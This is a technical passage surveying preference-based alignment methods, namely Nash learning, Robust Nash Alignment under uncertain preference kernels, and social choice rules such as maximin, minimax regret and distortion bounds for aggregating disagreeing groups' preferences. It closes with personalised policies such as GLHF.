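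With a suitable decreasing step size, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. At $\tau=0.05$ this bound falls to 0.1 only after about 32,000 rounds.

On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, the judge PaLM 2 preferred the best version of Nash-MD to RLHF in 59.8 per cent of comparisons. Versions trained against other blends of opponent scored from 28 to 56 per cent. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94 per cent of the time but won 15 per cent of comparisons against RLHF, which illustrates why the choice of opponent matters. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment does not establish whether Nash-MD or RLHF is better, because the two used different learned models.

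### Robust Nash Alignment

Nash learning treats the estimated kernel as exact. When 51 per cent of the sample prefer one response to another, most of the population may well prefer the other, and the policy may depend on which response the majority prefers. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets an adversary change the kernel as well as choose the competing policy.

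For $m$ responses to a prompt, let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. The uncertainty set contains every kernel $p$ with

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}}\right]\le\rho.$$

Each term is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no (Bernoulli) distributions. The term is 0.0008 for moving a 52 per cent majority to an even split, and 0.059 for moving a two-to-one majority there. All pairs share the budget $\rho$, so the set is not rectangular and the adversary cannot push every pair to its own worst case at once.

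The robust policy solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu,\;p\in\mathcal P}\ \Big\{P_p(\pi\succ\nu)-\tau\big[K(\pi)-K(\nu)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\nu$ is the competitor and $K$ is a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Leaving the penalties aside, the value of this problem is a lower bound on the policy's win rate against any competitor, under any kernel in the set. In the cycle with equal groups and $\rho=0.05$, the equal mixture still has the best guarantee, a win rate of 0.43, while always giving A guarantees only 0.19.

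The penalties weaken the bound for competitors that differ greatly from the reference policy. When $\tau=0.05$ and the reference policy gives each of three responses equally often, the bound can drop by up to 0.055 against a competitor that always gives the same response.

The radius needed to cover sampling error can be surprisingly large. With 8 responses there are 28 pairs, and even with 100 comparisons of each pair, the radius must be about 0.21 for 95 per cent confidence. Most preference datasets have one comparison per prompt, so developers would have to rely on a learned kernel, whose errors are harder to bound.

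### Why the exact problem is hard

For a fixed policy and kernel, the competitor's best reply has the same exponential form as the RLHF policy. Substituting it leaves the adversary to minimise

$$-\tau\log\sum_j\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)\,\exp\!\big(-P_p(\pi\succ j)/\tau\big)$$

over the kernels in the set. This function is concave in $p$, so it can have many separate local minima on the boundary of the set. Minimising a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, though Ahmed and colleagues do not prove that this particular problem is.

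The difficulty comes from the competitor's KL penalty. Without it, some single response would always be a best reply, so we could solve a convex problem for each response and take the lowest value. Ahmed and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the shared budget, but the worst kernel for two fixed policies is easy to find. It shifts the log-odds of each pair by $-(\pi_i\nu_j-\pi_j\nu_i)/\gamma$, where only $\gamma$ remains to be determined.

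### The four-player version

Ahmed and colleagues solve a more tractable problem in which the adversary pays for changing the kernel. They add

$$\gamma\,\big(D(p,\hat p)-\rho\big)$$

to the objective, where $D$ is the total divergence on the left of the set's definition and $\gamma$ is its price. There are now four players: the policy and the price try to raise the objective, and the competitor and the kernel try to lower it. In the exact problem the best price depends on the competitor. In the proxy the price has to be set first, which can only lower the value, so the proxy's value is still a valid lower bound, apart from a small error $\delta$ that comes from keeping all probabilities between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

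The algorithm needs the joint problem over the competitor and the kernel to be convex. The objective contains a product of the two, which is not convex by itself, but the KL terms add enough curvature to make the problem convex if $\tau\gamma\ge 1/4$. The algorithm therefore keeps $\gamma$ at or above some $\gamma_{\min}\ge 1/(4\tau)$. Ahmed and colleagues show that the proxy's value is then at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ below the exact value.

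This allowance is large at the settings they use. It is at least $\rho/(4\tau)$, which equals 1 for $\rho=0.2$ and $\tau=0.05$, and a bound of 1 is uninformative because a difference in win rates can never exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 at the same $\tau$ would require a radius $\rho$ of at most 0.002.

A further assumption in the paper would remove the gap, but it cannot hold as stated. It requires the optimal dual variable to be at least $\gamma_{\min}$ for every pair of policies. When the two policies are the same, the win rate is one half under every kernel, so the optimal dual variable is zero, which is below $\gamma_{\min}$.

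In each round, all four players take a gradient step, with a correction for how the gradient has changed since the previous round. The algorithm returns the average of the policies over $T$ rounds. If $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, the robust value of this average policy falls short of the best by at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt T$. More training does not reduce $\rho\gamma_{\min}$. The constant in front of $1/\sqrt T$ grows exponentially as $\tau$ falls. At $\tau=0.05$ the bound is uninformative for at least the first few hundred million rounds.

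### Tests of the robust method

Ahmed and colleagues say that their experiments do not verify any of these guarantees, and each experiment uses an algorithm other than the one in the theorems. The first experiment has 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses. Preferences among the responses form a cycle with one slim majority and two solid ones. The problem is small enough for training to solve the adversary's part exactly. At radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the robust policies raised the worst-case value by 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 over a non-robust Nash policy, with gains on every prompt. They closed more than 90 per cent of the gap to the best possible value. However, the policy trained at 0.4 did worse on average than the non-robust one when the kernel could move by only 0.05 or 0.1.

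In the second test, a language model wrote eight continuations for the opening sentence of each of 8,000 IMDb film reviews. Three simulated groups preferred detailed, concise or balanced text, and the nominal kernel was the average of their preferences. Ahmed and colleagues drew 600 altered kernels for each prompt and measured the share under which the robust policy won at least half of its comparisons with the non-robust one. This share was between 77 and 99 per cent for every combination of radii in their main table.

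That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a win rate of 50.1 per cent counts as a full success, and so does a tie. The robust policy also succeeded most often under kernels close to the nominal one, where robustness should matter least. A rival can beat an exactly solved Nash policy under the nominal kernel only by moving further from the reference policy, and only by a small margin at $\tau=0.01$, the setting in that table. Part of the advantage may therefore come from differences in training.

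The third test used TL;DR summaries by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The nominal kernel came from PairRM, a model that reads both summaries before scoring them, and three larger language models that had taken no part in training acted as judges. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 prompts on which each judge preferred the robust policy's summary to that of the non-robust method, Nash-MD:

| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
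|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| 0.05 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 73.2 |

The robust method won in five of the six configurations and tied in the other, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With a Bradley-Terry model as the nominal kernel, and Gemma-2B as a second model to train, it scored above 50 per cent in ten of twelve configurations, including all six at a radius of 0.05. This test is the most convincing of the three because the judges' preferences were not built from the training kernel. However, the robust method also trains its competitor, while Nash-MD uses a fixed blend, so the gain may not come from the uncertain kernel. Training the competitor with a fixed kernel would separate the two explanations.

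Under the PairRM kernel, only 1.4 per cent of 1,000 triples of summaries formed a cycle. The closest Bradley-Terry fit to each triple missed the preference probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average. A single reward would approximate this machine judge fairly well, but the figures are little evidence about people who disagree on values.

### One kernel for the whole population

Robust Nash Alignment does without a single reward but still uses one preference kernel for everyone. An entry of 60 per cent could mean that everyone chooses A over B six times in ten, or that 60 per cent of people always want A and the rest always want B. Without KL penalties, the Nash policy always gives A in both cases, so in the second case the 40 per cent who want B never get it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment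 always depends on whose interests count. In Robust Nash Alignment, the interests that count are those of the people the kernel averages over, in proportion to their numbers.

The guarantee also requires the uncertainty set to contain the kernel of the people who will use the model. In the cycle with three equal groups, a set built around the average kernel needs a radius of 1.91 to contain any one group's kernel. At that radius, the best win rate that any policy can guarantee is one in six. The experiments trained with radii of at most 0.4.

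## What a worst-case guarantee means when people disagree

Suppose a developer has two reward functions and trains a policy to do well under whichever is worse. If the functions are two estimates of what one person wants, and one of them is correct, the coverage guarantee applies, so the policy's true reward is at least its worst-case reward. If they are the correct rewards of two groups of users, there is no single true reward for the uncertainty set to contain. The calculation is the same, but it now gives the reward of the worst-served group, and maximising that reward is a choice about fairness.

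If the set contains hypotheses about one person, further comparisons eventually rule out the wrong ones, and the developer can stop being cautious. But if it contains the preferences of real people who disagree, more data only confirms that both groups exist. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that standard preference training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. LaCroix separates conflict among the people a system serves or affects from two other sources of misalignment, badly specified objectives and missing information. Fixing one does not fix the others, so a transparent system that pursues its stated objective perfectly can still sacrifice one group's interests to another's.

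The same uncertainty set can sometimes represent either uncertainty about one user or disagreement among many. A developer who doesn't know which of two groups the current user belongs to has two hypotheses about that user, and the worst-case reward is a lower bound for that conversation. Over a million conversations, however, each hypothesis is true of some users.

### Three rules and three responses

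Suppose 90 per cent of users value responses A, B and C at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.65, while the other 10 per cent value them at 0, 0.6 and 0.65. The model must always give the same response. A group's regret is the value of the response it values most minus the value of the one it gets.

| Response | Majority | Minority | Average | Largest regret | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
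| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Maximising the average selects A, minimax regret selects B, and maximin selects C. If the policy may randomise, minimax regret gives A 28 per cent of the time and B otherwise, which reduces the largest regret to 0.22. The other two rules still select a single response.

If the two columns were hypotheses about one user, C would guarantee that user 0.65 whichever hypothesis was right. With two real groups, the developer has no such uncertainty to guard against, and choosing C over A gives each majority user 0.35 less and each minority user 0.65 more.

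### The case for each rule

Defenders of maximin can object that A gives the minority nothing, although two responses that the minority values at 0.6 or more were available. People do not choose to be in a minority, and they may have no other model to use. Maximin also does not require knowing the size of each group, which is useful because labellers may not be representative of users. Maximising the average does depend on group sizes, since A has the highest average only while the minority makes up less than a third of users. MaxMin-RLHF and RMOD both use maximin.

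The main weakness of maximin is that it ignores how much everyone outside the worst-off group loses. If C were worth only 0.61 to both groups, maximin would still select it over B. Each majority user would lose 0.09 so that each minority user could gain 0.01, although the majority is nine times as large.

The average counts each person equally. Among 100 users, moving from B to A gives 90 people 0.3 more and 10 people 0.6 less, a net gain of 21. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi to justify weighted sums. If a group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

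Maximin breaks one of those axioms. When two groups want opposite answers, maximin can rank a coin toss between the answers above either answer, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. An egalitarian can reply that the coin toss is fairer, so the axiom suits a single decision-maker better than a group. Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights, so counting everyone equally is a further assumption.

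Minimax regret began as a rule for uncertainty. Savage suggested it without endorsing it, and Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to MDPs whose users cannot state their reward function precisely. With $\mathcal R$ for the set of rewards that fit what the user has said so far, they solve

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',r)-R(\pi,r)\Big].$$

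If the solution has a largest regret of $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ under any reward in the set. The dynamic programming used for maximin does not work for regret, because it would let the adversary choose a different reward at each stage. Regan and Boutilier instead find the best policy against a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward and a rival policy. They then add the pair that causes the most regret and repeat until no new pair increases the largest regret. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) also used minimax regret, and *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) applied it to offline planning.

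Their main argument against maximin is that a low reward should count against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward. This carries over well to groups of people, because a group that dislikes every available response has little regret, so it cannot decide the outcome. The number $\delta$ is then the largest concession any group makes.

Minimax regret has an odd defect, though, because adding a response it doesn't pick can change its choice among the others. Suppose we add a response D, which the minority values at 1.0 and the majority at 0. Minimax regret doesn't pick D, because the majority's regret for it is 1. But adding D raises the minority's regret for B from 0.05 to 0.40, so the rule switches from B to C. The average still picks A and maximin still picks C.

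### What comparisons leave open

A preference label depends only on the difference between two rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, majority users in the example choose A over B 57 per cent of the time, and minority users choose B over A 65 per cent of the time. Adding 0.1 to all the minority's rewards makes them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.75 but leaves every choice probability the same, so no number of labels could reveal the change. The lowest values of A, B and C across the two groups are then 0.1, 0.7 and 0.65, and maximin picks B. If the added constant is larger than 0.7, maximin picks A.

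Maximin can therefore pick any of the three responses, depending on a constant that the data do not determine. To apply it, a developer has to decide whether a minority user who gets C is better or worse off than a majority user who gets C.

Grand-Clément notes that when there is only one reward, adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal. When there are several hypotheses about one person's reward, adding a constant to just one of them can change the robust choice. Developers can deal with this by measuring the reward under every hypothesis from the same starting point, such as the reward of the reference policy. The worst case is then a bound on that person's improvement. Doing the same for two groups means either assuming that the starting point is equally good for both or deciding that any difference doesn't matter.

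Adding the constant does not change which response the average or minimax regret picks. It raises every response's average by the same amount, and it leaves each group's regret unchanged because it raises the rewards for the group's best response and the response it gets equally. Rescaling a group's rewards can change both choices. If we multiply the minority's rewards by 0.4, the largest regret for A falls to 0.26 and minimax regret picks A. If we multiply them by 8, minimax regret picks C and the average picks B.

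Labels carry some information about scale, because a larger gap in reward makes a person's choices more consistent. But this helps only if everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given gap, since a careful person with a mild preference can produce the same labels as a careless person with a strong one.

Halpern and colleagues describe another egalitarian rule, Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together. It ranks a response worth 2 to everyone above one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, although the averages are equal. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the ranking, but adding a constant can. In the example, B has the higher Nash welfare, but adding 0.1 to the minority's rewards puts A ahead.

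### Attempts to make rewards comparable

One remedy is to normalise the rewards by giving each group the same zero point. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare as the gain over choosing at random between two responses. The table applies this idea to the three responses, along with two other zero points:

| Zero point | Majority (A, B, C) | Minority (A, B, C) | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
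| As first stated | 1.00, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.00, 0.60, 0.65 | C |
| A random response | 0.22, −0.08, −0.13 | −0.42, 0.18, 0.23 | B |
| The group's best response | 0.00, −0.30, −0.35 | −0.65, −0.05, 0.00 | B |
| Response A | 0.00, −0.30, −0.35 | 0.00, 0.60, 0.65 | A |

Each of these zero points removes the dependence on the unknown constant, but they lead to different responses. Using each group's best response as zero turns maximin into minimax regret. If A is zero, which might seem natural when the reference policy already gives A, any change is a loss for the majority, so maximin keeps A. A developer could also rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but then someone who finds all the responses almost equally good would count as much as a student whose financial aid depends on the answer.

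Limiting how far the adversary can change the groups' weights, as TPO does, can reduce the dependence on the zero point. The robust choice is A if the minority's weight cannot exceed a third, B if it can exceed a third but not a half, and C if it can exceed a half. Adding 0.1 to the minority's rewards now matters only if the limit is above a half. But changes of scale still matter, and someone has to choose the limit.

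Asking people how strongly they feel seems more direct. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks exactly like one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. They cite work showing that, in some models, two comparisons per person can identify the different types of people, and that response times may also reveal the strength of preferences. However, the two-comparison models assume that rewards are linear in a response's features. A response whose features are all zero is then worth zero to everyone, so the models assume a common zero point.

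Regan and Boutilier suggest asking about gambles. In the example, a minority user would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 92 per cent chance of C and an 8 per cent chance of A. That answer places B on a scale between the user's worst and best responses, but doesn't show how bad that worst response is compared with another person's.

None of these methods solves the comparison problem from preference data alone, but not every comparison is arbitrary. In the college-advice example from the previous section, most people would agree that losing thousands of dollars of aid is worse than reading a few extra lines. That judgement is based on knowledge of the students' circumstances, not on their labels.

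### How much average value can be lost

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a concept from this field called distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the policy that a method learns. The paper assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same precision $b$, so a person with reward function $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(y)-u(y')))$.

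Suppose $b=5$. One fifth of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so the labels barely distinguish it from the other responses, even though its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. This happens because the strong preference is ten times as large as the weak one but moves the choice probability only four times as far from one half.

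Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is 1.08 at $b=1$ and 2.53 at $b=5$. Nash learning achieves this bound. Its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average value, and the shape of $\sigma$ limits how much worse it can then be.

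RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL constraint, its distortion can be as high as about $b$ when $b$ is large, but it never exceeds the square of the bound above. With a KL constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially in $b$. This can happen because the reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, while the constraint can force the policy to choose between two responses that labellers rarely compared with each other.

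Distortion is also a worst-case measure, but its worst case is taken over hypotheses about people's rewards. One of these hypotheses is true, so the guarantee again holds for the actual case. Gölz and colleagues first settle the fairness question by choosing the average, and they assume that rewards are comparable between people. A developer who preferred maximin could also choose that rule first and then guard against errors in each group's estimated reward. Low distortion does not protect minorities, and Nash learning picks A in the original example.

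### Extreme and strategic groups

A common objection to maximin is that a tiny group can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose one user in a thousand values A, B and C at 0 and a refusal to answer at 0.1, while everyone else values a refusal at 0.2. Maximin picks the refusal. Minimax regret still picks B, because the small group's regret under B is only 0.1. But if the group's members claim to value a refusal at 1.0, minimax regret also picks the refusal.

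Large groups can exaggerate too. In the original example, the majority could report that C is worth 0.5 to them instead of 0.65. Maximin would then pick B, which they value more than C. If every group does this, the reported rewards stop being informative.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found evidence that protecting a few people can lower average welfare. They fitted preferences for 2,387 annotators of language-model responses. Maximising average welfare, using RLHF and following a randomly chosen annotator each left some people worse off than random answers would. The researchers then maximised average welfare subject to a floor on each person's welfare. This removed the worst harms but lowered the average, and the loss grew as they raised the floor. A small number of annotators accounted for that loss. They may have had unusual tastes, but their fitted preferences may also have been partly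 noise, since they came from each annotator's own comparisons.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that setting a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the A, B, C example, a floor of 0.5 for the minority rules out A and leaves B as the best average. A low floor therefore protects people from very bad outcomes without letting them decide everything. Setting the highest floor that everyone can meet is the same as maximin.

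A different remedy for exaggeration is to count only which response each person prefers, not how strongly. For example, the model can answer each query as a randomly chosen person would. Nobody then gains by misreporting, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the expected results, at least in the limit. But this method also ignores real differences in strength, so if a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, the loss in average value can be arbitrarily large. On their four datasets, about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and language-model responses, the loss was limited.

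A supporter of maximin would also defend the tiny group's influence if its members really do suffer under every other response. The harder cases are people who lie or who want the model to harm others. Excluding them requires a decision about whose preferences count, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting floors and weights concentrates power in whoever makes that decision. They add that anyone using ordinary RLHF already makes this decision implicitly when choosing labellers.

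### Compromises and separate policies

A compromise can also be a response that nobody much wants. Halpern and colleagues report a similar criticism of reward models, which tend to favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Suppose one group values a blunt answer at 1 and a gentle one at 0, another group has the opposite values, and both value a vague answer at 0.3. If the policy has to give one response, maximin picks the vague answer. A coin toss between the blunt and gentle answers would give each group 0.5 on average. The objection is weak when both groups value the compromise highly.

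Where possible, it is better to give the groups different answers. In the A, B, C example, a model that gives A to the majority and C to the minority has the highest average, no regret and the highest possible minimum. It is therefore the best choice under all three rules, and nobody has to compare one group's rewards with the other's.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show how to learn such a policy when groups overlap. Their method, GLHF, keeps a probability distribution over responses for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the distributions for that user's groups. Each comparison updates all the groups the labeller belongs to. Training a separate policy for each group would not work, because a user may be both young and a parent but can receive only one answer. Training one for every combination of $K$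 yes-or-no traits could require $2^K$ policies.

With enough data, GLHF gives every listed group the same distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for the whole population, measured against that group's own best fixed distribution. The guarantee averages rewards within each group but does not compare them between groups. It is much stronger when members of a group share a favourite response.

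Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person and six overlapping groups. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF. It did worse under Nash learning, which chooses one policy for the whole population, than under random choice (1.28 compared with 1.12). The theory gives no guarantee for comparisons without noise, which this test used, but GLHF kept its advantage over Nash learning when the researchers added noise. This is encouraging evidence for personalisation, although the researchers selected the groups after seeing some of the data, and four coffees are far simpler than open-ended text.

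A single model can provide personalisation. MAESTRO lets users state a trade-off in the prompt, and Lee and colleagues report that training its one model took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the compute needed to train a separate model for each trade-off. But the developer needs to know something about each user, and people may not want to reveal their age, income or beliefs to get a suitable answer.

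Separate policies also do not settle disagreements about answers that affect other people. A personalised policy would satisfy a user who wants help deceiving someone, but not the person deceived. In the kidney-allocation task that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, people disagree about which of the patients should receive a kidney that only one can have.
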